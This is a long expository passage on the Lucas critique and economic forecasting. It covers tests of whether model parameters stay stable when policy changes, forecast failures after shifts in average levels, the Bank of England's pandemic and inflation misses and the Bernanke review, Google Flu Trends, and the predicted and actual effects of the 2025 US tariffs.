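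An importer's response to a tariff also depends on how long they expect it to last. An importer who expects it to end next year can run down stocks and wait, while one who expects it to last has a reason to look for another supplier.

### Lucas's remedy

Lucas proposed modelling policy as a rule and making people's behaviour depend on it. In his notation,

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

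The first equation describes how the government sets its policy $x_t$ in response to the state of the economy $y_t$, where $\lambda$ defines the rule and $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance. In the second, the behavioural coefficients $\theta$ are a function of $\lambda$, so the modeller has to estimate that function instead of a single set of coefficients.

In the unemployment example, $\lambda$ is the average inflation rate $m$ the government aims for. The modeller estimates the structural parameters, 5 and 0.5, and assumes that people's expectations are right on average under whatever rule is in force (economists call this rational expectations). Solving the model again under the new rule gives an intercept of $5 + 0.5m$. With $m = 6$, the intercept is 8 and average unemployment is 5 percent, which is correct.

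The result here depends heavily on the assumption about expectations. In the data from the 2 percent years, $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ and $u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$ fit equally well. As Vansteenberghe recounts, the economist Thomas Sargent made the general point in 1976 that two such equations can have identical errors and differ only in which one still holds after the policy rule changes.

Economists first tried to add the remedy to existing models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes how to simulate these models with rational expectations, and applies the method to constant money supply growth in versions of two US models, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model. Later, DSGE models included the remedy from the start. A modeller with data from many different rules could also learn $\theta(\lambda)$ directly, which is roughly what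 the wide training in DSGE-Gym achieved, but few real economies have had enough different rules for that.

The remedy works only for policy changes that people understand, a restriction that people who cite it often leave out. If a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn about the new policy slowly and in different ways, and an economist has no basis for predicting how their behaviour will change. Lucas thought that neither the models of the day nor any "conceivable future models" could forecast the effects of such policies. He would not give a firm estimate for the US tax credit of 1962, because it was new and nobody could say what rule firms thought lay behind it. A tariff that a government announces, suspends and revises within months is much closer to a series of decisions with no announced pattern than to a rule.

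### Which parameters are structural?

The remedy also requires that the parameters the modeller calls structural stay the same. A common assumption in DSGE models, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, is that a fixed share of firms can change prices in each period. That may be harmless when inflation is between 1 and 4 percent. But at 50 percent inflation, a price set a year ago has lost a third of its real value, and the firm won't wait for its turn to change it. The share of firms changing prices therefore depends on policy, even though the model treats it as a constant. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists regularly criticise this assumption, and a similar one about long wage contracts, for this reason.

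Sergi traces the disagreement to two readings of Lucas. On the first, a model that derives behaviour from individuals' best choices has stable parameters by construction. Economists at the Bank of Israel, for example, described their DSGE model as "immune" to the critique. On the second, economists should check stability against data, whatever theory the model came from. Charles Plosser, an economist who takes the first reading, has complained that current DSGE models fail Lucas's test.

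The second reading is more convincing, and Lucas himself later stated it clearly. In 1979 he and Sargent wrote that whether a particular model is structural "is an empirical, not a theoretical" question. A theory of individual choice gives some reason to hope that preferences and technology will stay the same, but the modeller may still have described them incorrectly.

The data may not be enough to determine a simulator's parameters. Vansteenberghe cites a 2009 estimate of how rarely firms change prices. It used methods that allow for weak evidence, and its confidence interval had no upper limit. When a modeller puts a precise figure into a simulator anyway, most of that precision comes from somewhere other than the data.

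### Did fitted equations break when policy changed?

The best-studied case is the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation, which began under Paul Volcker in October 1979. If the critique matters in practice, equations that accurately describe the economy before that date should be much less accurate after it.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, first checked that policy had changed. They fitted an equation for the Fed's interest rate to data from 1966 to 1979 and applied it to the years up to 1997. Its typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. Only one of the two formal tests found some evidence of a break in 1979, but Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for one because of the known events at the Fed.

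Estrella and Fuhrer then compared two kinds of equation for inflation and for output. Backward-looking equations, the kind Lucas attacked, use only past values. Forward-looking equations come from theories of optimising firms and households and include what people expect next. The backward-looking equations explained 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of the variation in output, while the forward-looking ones fitted worse than a constant. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that this measure is not quite fair to the forward-looking equations because of the way they estimated them. They also found that some forward-looking models may be less stable across policy changes than the backward-looking models that fit better, so a model with a bad theory of expectations can evidently do worse than a model with none.

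In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2005) suggested why statistical models such as VARs often showed no break even though the Fed's behaviour had changed. In plausible forward-looking models, policy shifts of the size seen in US history only slightly change the coefficients a statistician would estimate. On this account, the Lucas critique is correct, but US monetary policy hasn't changed enough for it to matter much. Vansteenberghe reports that Rudebusch also thought weak tests were an unlikely explanation.

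The super-exogeneity test is a standard check of whether an equation's coefficients stay the same when the process behind its explanatory variables changes. In 2001, the economist Jesper Lindé concluded that this test cannot detect the Lucas critique in samples as short as those available in practice, even when the critique matters.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another reason why the tests might miss a break. They generated artificial data from a small DSGE model in which only the central bank's rule changed, from a weak response to inflation to a strong one. Then they fitted a popular backward-looking model to the data and ran the usual tests, which often failed to find the break. The new rule changed the fitted coefficients, but it also made the simulated economy calmer, so the equations' random errors became smaller. The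 tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after the break. When they aren't, the larger errors from the first period can hide the change in the coefficients.

A simpler example shows how much a policy rule can matter. A variable $x$ depends on the expected future values of itself and of a policy variable, with weights $a$ and $b$, and policy responds to $x$ with strength $c$. If $a = b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$, expectations can be self-fulfilling, and last period's $x$ enters the solution with a coefficient of 0.8. If the policymaker cuts $c$ to 0.5, that coefficient drops to zero, even though $a$ and $b$ stay the same.

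When Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in the size of the errors, they found instability in both the artificial data and actual US data. The US result is stronger evidence, because people in the artificial economy have rational expectations and so the critique holds there automatically. But it doesn't prove that policy caused the instability, since other changes around 1980 could have altered the coefficients. A statistically clear break also doesn't measure how wrong a policy simulation would have been.

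Rudebusch's result offers some reassurance about modest changes in interest-rate policy, but neither side of the dispute offers much about changes larger than any in the data. The equations either stayed stable because the past policy changes were small, as Rudebusch argues, or weren't stable in the first place, as Lubik and Surico argue.

More recent work has found a possible effect of policy that the earlier tests didn't look for. The Phillips curve has become much flatter in the data over the past few decades. Vansteenberghe's 2026 survey discusses Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro's explanation that central banks got better at stabilising inflation. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up prices, the data will show little connection between unemployment and inflation, even if the underlying connection is as strong as ever. A government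 that took the flat curve as a structural fact might wrongly conclude that it could stimulate the economy and push unemployment down without causing inflation.

### Modest changes of policy

Central banks still use fitted models to make decisions every few weeks. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) defends this practice. It starts from a weakness in Lucas's thought experiment, in which a government changes its policy once and for all. People who have seen policy change before will expect that it may change again. They aren't sure which regime they are in, so they judge by what the government does.

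Leeper and Zha built an artificial economy in which money growth follows either a low regime that lasts 30 years on average or a high one that lasts 10. People never observe the regime directly, so each month they update its probability from the latest money growth. A policy action has a direct effect, which is what happens if people keep believing in the current regime, and an expectations-formation effect, which comes from people changing their beliefs about the regime. A fitted linear model can capture only the direct effect.

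As a warning sign, they compare the direct effect of a planned policy with the effects that policy surprises normally have:

$$\eta^* = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\, \tilde\varepsilon_{T+K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}} .$$

Here $\tilde\varepsilon$ is each month's planned departure from the usual policy, in standard deviations, $C_s$ is the effect of such a departure $s$ months later, and $K$ is the number of months ahead. If the result is near or beyond 2, the policy would look unusual under the current regime, and people might start to doubt that the regime still holds.

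The persistence of policy departures matters more than their size. In the simplest case, every departure has the same effect at the end of a year. A single departure of 2 standard deviations then gives $2/\sqrt{12} = 0.6$, which is unremarkable, but twelve departures of 0.7 in the same direction give $8.4/\sqrt{12} = 2.4$. Leeper and Zha found the same in their artificial economy, where a small but persistent change was more likely to upset the linear model than a large but brief one.

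They then applied the measure to a VAR of the post-war US economy. Many of the options that Fed officials routinely discuss were modest, and some of these still moved the forecasts enough to matter for a decision. So the fitted model is probably good enough for a useful range of policies. The measure gives only a rough boundary, though, because a high value means that people might change their beliefs, and such a change may not matter if the two possible regimes are similar.

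The US tariff increases of 2025 are well outside any such range, because they raised the average tariff to nearly twice its highest level in the previous half-century.

### Predicting a new rule from estimated responses

McKay and Wolf (2023) prove in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, in a large class of models, an economist can predict the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the model's equations. The economist needs only good estimates of how the economy responded to enough different policy surprises under the old rule.

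Suppose, for example, that an oil shock raises inflation by 1 point this year, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates by 1 point this year and half a point next year. Suppose also that economists have estimated the effects of two policy surprises. An unexpected 1-point rise this year lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points, and an announcement this year of a 1-point rise *next* year lowers it by 0.3 points, because people act on the news. To estimate what inflation would have been if the bank had done nothing, economists subtract the whole effect of the first surprise and half the effect of the second. Without the bank's response, the shock would have raised this year's inflation by $1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35$ points.

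The method extends to rules that respond to the economy. Let $x$ and $z$ be the paths of the economy and the policy instrument after the shock under the old rule, and let $\Theta_x$ and $\Theta_z$ contain the estimated effects of policy surprises on each. The new rule requires $\tilde A_x x + \tilde A_z z = 0$. The economist looks for a combination of surprises $\nu$ that makes the new rule hold at every date:

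$$\tilde A_x\,(x + \Theta_x \nu) + \tilde A_z\,(z + \Theta_z \nu) = 0 .$$

The paths $x + \Theta_x\nu$ and $z + \Theta_z\nu$ are then what would have happened under the new rule.

This gets around the Lucas critique because all the surprises arrive at the start. People learn the whole path of interest rates at once, as they would if the bank had announced the new rule. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha's older method, from 1995, uses a new surprise in every period. The interest rate follows the right path, but people keep expecting the old rule and are wrong every time. McKay and Wolf compared the methods in an artificial economy with a known answer. The older method predicted the wrong result, using two kinds of surprise brought the prediction closer, and using the full set reproduced the answer exactly.

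The result depends on two conditions. First, people must care only about the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, and not about the rule that produces it. Many standard models satisfy this condition, including some in which households differ widely in wealth, but models in which people try to infer hidden information from policy do not. Second, the economy outside the policy rule must be linear, so that doubling a change exactly doubles its effect and a cut has exactly the opposite effect of an equal rise.

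McKay and Wolf say that their method is therefore suited to policies that smooth the economy's ups and downs, and much less to policies that change its normal level, such as a new inflation target. This excludes the main example in Lucas's paper, because a government that raises average inflation from 2 to 6 percent changes the normal level, and sellers who infer general inflation from their own prices respond to the rule itself. It also excludes a permanent 20 percent tariff, which would change the normal level of trade.

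The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires a separate surprise for every future date and economists have convincing estimates for only a few kinds. McKay and Wolf asked how different rules would have changed the effects of a shock to investment technology. They used two well-known sets of US monetary surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual, and chose the mix that came closest to each rule. They could imitate several rules fairly well, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not a fixed interest rate, because rates still fell too much in the best available mix. The method worked partly because the shock they chose fades quickly. A longer-lasting shock would require evidence about longer-lasting policies.

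*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) examines how a central bank should use such estimates to choose its policy. In simulations based on US monetary policy, it compares the usual practice of treating the best estimates as if they were the truth with a Bayesian rule that takes their uncertainty into account. The Bayesian rule did better for at least 95 percent of the plausible parameter values. Median regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible choice, was almost 8 times as high under the usual practice as under the Bayesian rule when policy worked through repeated surprises, and 3 times as high when the bank announced its path in advance.

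They also used data up to the end of 2005 to work out what the Fed should have done from the start of 2006. If the Fed had acted through repeated surprises, both approaches called for much higher interest rates than the actual ones. But this would have required large surprises in the same direction for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised. If the Fed had instead announced its path, the recommendation from the best estimates changed shape and even sign, while the Bayesian rule recommended a moderate rise followed by cuts. Avoiding the Lucas critique does little to help a central bank if the estimates are too uncertain to show whether rates should go up or down.

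In a 2026 presentation, Wolf reduces the role of economic theory in this approach to filling in responses to policies for which there are no estimates. Theory may supply only a small share of the responses for routine interest-rate decisions, but it supplies nearly all of them for a policy with no close precedent.

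## When the average level jumps

A forecast can fail even if nobody has revised their expectations in the way Lucas described. After a location shift, a variable settles at a new average, but the model's forecasts keep reverting towards the old one. Hendry and several co-authors have argued since the 1990s that such shifts cause most of the large forecast failures in economics.

### The pull of the old average

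Suppose that inflation has for years varied around an average of 2 percent. Each quarter it keeps 0.8 of the previous quarter's distance from that average, apart from random shocks. A model fitted to those years forecasts inflation $h$ quarters ahead as

$$\hat y_{T+h} = 2 + 0.8^h\,(y_T - 2).$$

Then the average moves to 6 percent, and inflation settles there. In the old model, 6 percent is an unusually high reading that will soon fade. Its forecast for the next quarter is $2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$, so it is too low by 0.8 on average. The error grows with the horizon:

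| Quarters ahead | Old model's forecast | Average error | Average error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The general formula follows from the error analysis by Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. If the persistence $\rho$ is unchanged and the average moves from $\mu$ to $\mu^*$, the average error is

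$$(1-\rho^h)\,(\mu^* - \mu).$$

The time since the jump doesn't appear in the formula, so the model makes the same errors quarter after quarter until someone refits it.

A forecast that inflation will stay at its current rate uses no economics, yet it beats the model at every horizon in the table. But it treats every random blip as permanent. If the average had stayed at 2 percent, the no-change forecast's typical error would have been 5 percent larger than the model's one quarter ahead and 31 percent larger eight quarters ahead. This extra error is small compared with missing by 3.3 points every time.

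### Why changed responses are easy to miss

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, lists other problems that can affect a forecast, including poor theory, missing variables, badly estimated coefficients and inaccurate data. Most of these make forecasts less precise without pushing them in one direction for long.

Even when the response coefficients change, forecast errors tend to cancel out if the average stays the same. Suppose that persistence in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the average remains 2. When inflation is at 3, the old model predicts 2.8 instead of 2.4, which is 0.4 too high. When inflation is at 1, it predicts 1.2 instead of 1.6, which is 0.4 too low.

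Such changes are also hard to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy 1,000 times, for 120 periods each, and changed the sign of three of its four response coefficients halfway through. The averages stayed the same. A standard test detected the break less than a quarter of the time, even though Hendry had set up the test to be as powerful as possible.

Hendry concludes that the Lucas critique does not explain why forecasts fail, because the critique is about changes in how people respond. He also argues that sensible people who live with unpredictable jumps will use simple rules, such as expecting no change, and that these rules need not change when policy does. The second argument is less convincing, because a firm that knows its tax credit will end in December does not need a rule for guessing.

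Averages and responses are also hard to separate, because a change in responses can move the average. The model in the example is $y_t = 0.4 + 0.8\,y_{t-1}$. If the 0.4 stays fixed but persistence rises to about 0.933, the average moves from 2 to 6. Hendry allowed for this possibility in 2000, and Castle and colleagues later worked out its consequences. A policy that changes people's behaviour can therefore cause the location shift that ruins the forecast.

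### Good forecasts and bad advice

Undetected changes in the responses may do little harm to forecasts, but they matter a great deal for policy. In the first half of Hendry's simulation, raising the second variable by 1 lowers the first by 0.2 in the next period, but in the second half it raises the first by 0.2. Suppose the government controls the second variable. A model fitted to all 120 periods mixes the two halves, and its estimated policy effects sometimes resemble one half and sometimes the other. The model could therefore get the direction of a policy's effect wrong, even though its forecasts would show no lasting bias.

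After a location shift, the no-change forecast can beat every model in a forecasting contest. But it contains no interest rate or tariff, so it can't predict what would happen if either changed.

A model that forecasts badly can also still be useful for policy. In the slides *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, Hendry gives the example of a rocket that is forecast to land on the moon on 4 July, but a meteor knocks it off course. The forecast was badly wrong, but nobody would blame Newton's theory of gravity. Hendry therefore recommends using separate models for forecasting and policy, and not choosing a policy model by its forecasting record.

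An unforeseen shock can be a fair explanation for a failed forecast, but if the owner of a policy model blames every miss on one, no miss will ever count against the model. The owner needs to show that a shock caused the miss, for example by rerunning the forecast with the actual energy prices and checking how much of the error disappears.

### The pandemic

In 2015–19, the Bank of England's forecasts of GDP growth a year ahead had a root mean squared error (a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of 0.85 percentage points. From the start of 2020 to early 2021, it was 12.95. Both figures come from former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). Outside forecasters did about as badly in the later period, at 12.85.

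In the UK, the pandemic also broke the usual link between output and unemployment. Annual GDP growth swung from −28 to +25 percent, as Hendry and John Muellbauer report in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*. Unemployment hardly responded, because the government's furlough scheme kept idle workers in their jobs. A simulator fitted to earlier recessions would have predicted mass unemployment from a fall in output that large. In the United States, which relied more on unemployment benefits and stimulus cheques, unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020 alone.

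Even forecasters who knew about the furlough scheme could get its effect wrong. By convention, the Bank assumed that the government would follow its announced policies, so its February 2021 forecast had the scheme ending on the date then announced, although people widely expected an extension. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was well below the forecast.

The extreme months then made it harder to fit models to data that included them. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumer spending and prices from December 1988 to May 2020, and estimated that the shocks of March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times the normal size.

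Standard fitting methods square each error, so a shock 70 times the normal size counts as much as 4,900 normal ones. The three months together outweigh the previous 31 years by about 15 to 1, and the fitting procedure will greatly distort the coefficients to reduce errors that large. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months like any others, the model's predicted effects of a rise in unemployment grew explosively over time.

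They estimated how much larger the shocks were in each of these months and scaled the data down accordingly. This gave almost the same coefficients as leaving the three months out. But leaving them out made the forecast ranges far too narrow, because the model then didn't account for the increase in economic volatility.

Lenza and Primiceri wrote in mid-2020 that it was too early to know whether shocks would spread through the economy in the usual way. Giving the pandemic months less weight keeps them from distorting the coefficients estimated from earlier data, but it also discards most of the early evidence that the coefficients might have changed.

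### The inflation surge

Inflation rose around the world from 2021. Bernanke compared how well six central banks had forecast inflation in their own economies one year ahead. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
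| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

The errors grew by a factor of 4 to 13. Private forecasters of UK inflation had a typical error of 4.67, and their errors were so closely correlated with the Bank of England's (0.97) that agreement among forecasters was evidently no protection against being wrong.

In August 2021 the Bank of England predicted that inflation would peak at 4.0 percent at the end of that year and return towards 2 percent by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that about 4 points of this error disappeared when staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices. The original forecast had assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77 percent too low. Higher export prices in other countries, feeding into UK prices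 at the usual rate, explain nearly 1 point more. Staff attribute a further 2 points to firms passing these costs on faster and more fully than in the past.

So more than half of the error came from wrong inputs, and perhaps a quarter from a changed response. The second figure is much less certain, because staff inferred it from how goods prices behaved during the surge itself.

From August 2021 onwards, the Bank's two-year forecasts were too low by nearly 2 points on average. Wrong inputs do not explain these errors, because energy prices fell faster after their peak than the forecasts had assumed. The Bank thinks a likely cause is that higher prices led workers to ask for higher wages, which pushed prices up again. Whatever the cause, the errors look a lot like the ones in the worked example.

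Inflation did eventually come down, and by mid-2024 it was close to the August 2021 forecast. A forecast of no change made at the end of 2022 would have been more than 8 points too high by then. So a model whose forecasts never return to 2 percent would have done badly in this episode, as did a model whose forecasts always return on schedule.

Bank staff also compared the published forecasts for 2015–25 with several alternatives. A simple model that predicts inflation from its own past had errors about 20 percent larger than the Bank's one year ahead and about the same size two or three years ahead. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks. This is good evidence that the Bank did no worse than its rivals, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better, since such a simple model usually also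 pulls its forecasts back to an estimated average.

### The Bernanke review and its aftermath

The Bank commissioned Bernanke's review in 2023. He found that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of its peers, and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable given the size of the shocks. He was more critical of how the Bank learned from its errors. Staff built each quarter's forecast by making small adjustments to the last one, and they and the policymakers used their own judgement to compensate for problems in the models. Both habits can make it take longer to notice that the economy has changed.

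Some of the 12 recommendations address the tendency of forecasts to return to the old average. Bernanke wanted models that do not assume people's long-term inflation expectations always stay near the target, and that let higher prices raise wages as well as higher wages raise prices. He also recommended that staff regularly investigate large forecast errors, especially those that wrong inputs cannot explain, and that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

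By January 2026 the Bank had rebuilt the treatment of energy in its main DSGE model, COMPASS, and had developed a new model of global export prices. In its policy tools, interest rates now affected the economy sooner. It had also released the code for evaluating its forecasts. The main forecast had become a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of the policy committee accepts, and in 2025 the Bank published scenarios in which inflation stays high for longer.

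The gains in accuracy so far look modest. Staff ran the new COMPASS on the data available at each date since 2015, without human judgement. One year ahead, its inflation errors were about the same size as those of the published forecasts, and beyond that they were about 10 percent smaller. This comparison favours the new model, because its designers already knew about the surge. The core models are still linear, so they can't represent firms and workers who behave differently once inflation is high.

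Hendry and Muellbauer welcomed much of the review but thought it had missed the main problem. It did not criticise models for returning to an old average, or recommend that the Bank test whether the equations in its policy models stay the same when policy changes. They call such tests crucial and relatively easy. The tests are crucial, but calling them relatively easy is hard to reconcile with Hendry's own simulation, in which a test missed a major break three times out of four.

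### Google Flu Trends

Location shifts also affect models built from huge amounts of data. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The official figures, based on visits to doctors, took a week or two to arrive. Google's researchers tried about 50 million search terms and kept 45. In a holdout test on the 2007–08 season, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

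The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring and summer, and Google refitted it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that, from August 2011, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the official figure.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's improvements to its search engine were partly to blame. In 2011 Google began suggesting related search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people were ill. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google had not published the search terms it used.

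Official figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than Flu Trends did. But the search data was still useful. When Lazer and colleagues combined it with the delayed official figures and corrected for recent errors, the resulting estimates were more accurate than those from either source alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Repairing a forecast after the break

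Economic forecasters make similar corrections. The simplest is the intercept correction, which Lucas had seen in use. One version adds the latest forecast error to the model's constant term. In the inflation example, the latest forecast from the model $y_t = 0.4 + 0.8\,y_{t-1}$ was 0.8 too low, so the forecaster raises the constant from 0.4 to 1.2. With inflation at 6, the corrected forecast is 6 at every horizon, which is right.

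The latest miss of 0.8 may have come from a random shock, with the average still at 2. In that case, the same correction makes the eight-quarter forecast too high by 3.3. The forecaster has to decide whether the average has moved, usually from only a few observations.

A second repair is to model changes instead of levels. A model of how much inflation changes from quarter to quarter has no average level of inflation to return to. Hendry describes a test of this approach against the Norwegian central bank's model. Over 12 quarters, the bank's model forecast best. When the researchers split the same period into three shorter stretches, so that more of the forecasts started after a break, a model that extrapolated the latest growth rate was most often the most accurate.

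Differencing helped even more with UK productivity. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, spent a decade predicting that productivity growth would recover to roughly its old rate. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a smoothed version of differencing cut the typical forecast error by 75 percent for the decade after early 2010.

Forecasters can also discount old data, for instance by fitting the model only to recent years. After eight quarters of 6 percent inflation, the average over the last 40 quarters is still 2.8 percent, but the average over the last 12 is 4.7 percent. A model fitted to the shorter window adapts faster but has fewer observations for estimating everything else.

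Refitting sometimes produces a robust forecast by accident. Castle and colleagues fitted a very simple model to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020. It described the lockdowns terribly but forecast the next 18 months well, because fitting across the collapse pushed its estimated persistence towards 1, so it predicted almost no change from the latest value. A version with separate adjustments for the lockdowns forecast much worse, although it fitted the past much better.

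Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) say in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that the Bank could have used such methods during the inflation surge. When the next-quarter forecast misses in the same direction several times in a row, by more each time, they add a correction that keeps growing. If the last three errors were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, an ordinary intercept correction adds 1.5 to the next forecast, while theirs adds about 2.0.

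Castle and colleagues show that their approach would have worked well on UK inflation, but they designed it after the surge. A growing correction also overshoots when inflation turns, as it did at the end of 2022. Castle says in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* that the forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each shift. That exception is unavoidable because all these repairs need at least one error from the new conditions before they can work. Hendry and Muellbauer likewise note that the repaired productivity forecasts would have failed badly in 2020.

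These repairs don't improve policy advice either. Suppose a linear model predicts that raising interest rates will lower inflation by half a point. An intercept correction of 0.8 raises the forecasts with and without the rate rise by the same amount, so the predicted effect is still half a point, whether or not that estimate was right.

A correction can become useful for policy if the modeller finds out what caused the jump. In the 1970s, Hendry and three colleagues had to adjust a model of UK consumer spending for changes in purchase tax. Those adjustments later predicted the effects of introducing value added tax and of roughly doubling it in 1979. They worked because they measured how shoppers had responded to one sales tax, and the new tax was similar.

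## The US tariffs of 2025 as a test of policy models

In 2025 the US government raised tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s, and many economists predicted a sharp slowdown. Growth slowed only a little. That alone does not show that their models were wrong about tariffs, because a simulation of a new policy can be wrong for three reasons: the government may carry out a different policy from the one simulated, people may respond differently than they do in the model, or an unrelated event may affect the outcome.

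Let $F(p, \theta, u)$ be the outcome when the policy is $p$, people respond according to $\theta$, and other events are $u$. Hats mark what the modeller assumed. The error then splits into three parts:

$$y - \hat y = \underbrace{F(p,\hat\theta,\hat u) - F(\hat p,\hat\theta,\hat u)}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{F(p,\theta,\hat u) - F(p,\hat\theta,\hat u)}_{\text{responses}} + \underbrace{F(p,\theta,u) - F(p,\theta,\hat u)}_{\text{other events}} .$$

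Suppose a modeller expects a tariff of 20 percent, thinks each point of tariff cuts imports by 1 percent, and so predicts that imports will fall by 20 percent. But the government collects only 10 percent, each point cuts imports by 0.8 percent, and an investment boom adds 10 percent to imports. Imports rise by 2 percent, so the prediction is off by 22 percentage points. Correcting the tariff removes 10 points of the error, then correcting the effect per point removes 2, and adding the boom removes the last 10. If the modeller corrects the effect per point first, that removes 4 points and correcting the tariff then removes 8. The three parts always add up to the whole error, but the size of each part can depend on the order of the corrections.

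### What economists predicted in spring 2025

On 2 April 2025 the US government announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on most imports, with higher rates for some countries, such as 34 percent for China and 46 percent for Vietnam. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, simulated the effects. Down To Earth's *April 2 tariffs will reduce US economy size* reports the results for that announcement alone, and Blockworks' *US economy braces for the largest tariffs in over a century* gives the results for all 2025 tariffs up to that date.

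These simulations estimate only the effect of the tariffs. Forecasters also have to judge everything else, including whether the government will carry out its plans. The table lists simulations and forecasts separately. The official and private forecasts come from Econbrowser's *IMF, WSJ Forecasts for 2025 US Growth Revised Down* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *Economists Say Trade War Makes US Recession Almost a Coin Flip* (2025) and InvestmentNews' *Is tariff impact on inflation, recession risk overplayed?* (2025).

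| Who | Kind of prediction | US growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale | Model simulation, 2 April tariffs only | 0.5 points lower than without them |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Model simulation, all 2025 tariffs to 2 April | 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than without them |
| International Monetary Fund | Official forecast | 1.5%, a cut of 0.9 points since January |
| Wall Street Journal survey | Economists' judgement | 0.8%, down from 2.0% in January |
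| Bloomberg survey | Economists' judgement | 1.4%, down from 2.0% in March |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Private forecast | −0.1% |

(The Monetary Fund and Wall Street Journal figures measure growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.)

The 64 economists in the Journal's survey answered between 4 and 8 April. According to EconomicGreenfield (2025), they put the chance of a recession within a year at 45 percent on average, up from 22 percent in January. Individual answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent, so the economists did not agree on what a tariff shock this large would do.

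By January 2026 the Journal's panel put growth in 2025 at 2.3 percent, as GlobeSt reports. The first official estimate on the same basis was 2.2 percent, according to FloorDaily's *GDP Grew at 1.4% Rate in Q4 2025*. Statisticians have since revised individual quarters substantially. They first put growth in the fourth quarter at an annual rate of 1.4 percent, but the November 2026 figures in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, show 0.2 percent. The same figures show growth of 4 percent in the second quarter, and growth for the whole year is still roughly 2 percent.

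The January forecast was close, but the April forecast was 1.4 points too low. Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison for average output over the year. Average output grew by 2.1 percent, about what the Congressional Budget Office had projected before the tariffs, so a forecast that ignored the tariffs would have been very accurate.

### The tariff that importers paid

In late 2025, importers paid about half the official US tariff rate. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, compare the average statutory rate, which is the official rate, with the average rate importers paid. The statutory rate peaked at 32.8 percent in April and was 27.4 percent in September, when the paid rate was 14.1 percent. Both averages are weighted by the mix of imports in 2024, so a shift from heavily taxed goods to lightly taxed ones cannot explain the gap. The gap remained in November, when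 the statutory rate was about 27 percent and the paid rate 13 percent, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026).

Part of the gap came from shipping, because importers pay the old rate on goods already on their way when a tariff rises. Importers of British machine parts that arrived by air paid the new 10 percent tariff at once, while importers of British pumps that came by sea paid less than half of it in April and the full rate in May. Importers of the same kind of pump from Japan, shipped to the US east coast through the Panama Canal, did not pay the full rate until June.

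The government also exempted many products and some companies. Semiconductor importers faced a statutory rate of 24 percent but paid 9 percent. Goods from Canada and Mexico could avoid most of the tariffs if enough of their value came from within North America, but importers had to file paperwork to prove it. When tariffs were low, many didn't bother. Importers claimed the exemption on less than half of these goods in 2024 and on nearly 90 percent by September 2025. This increase accounts for about 2 points of the gap. Uneven enforcement and evasion account for an unknown amount.

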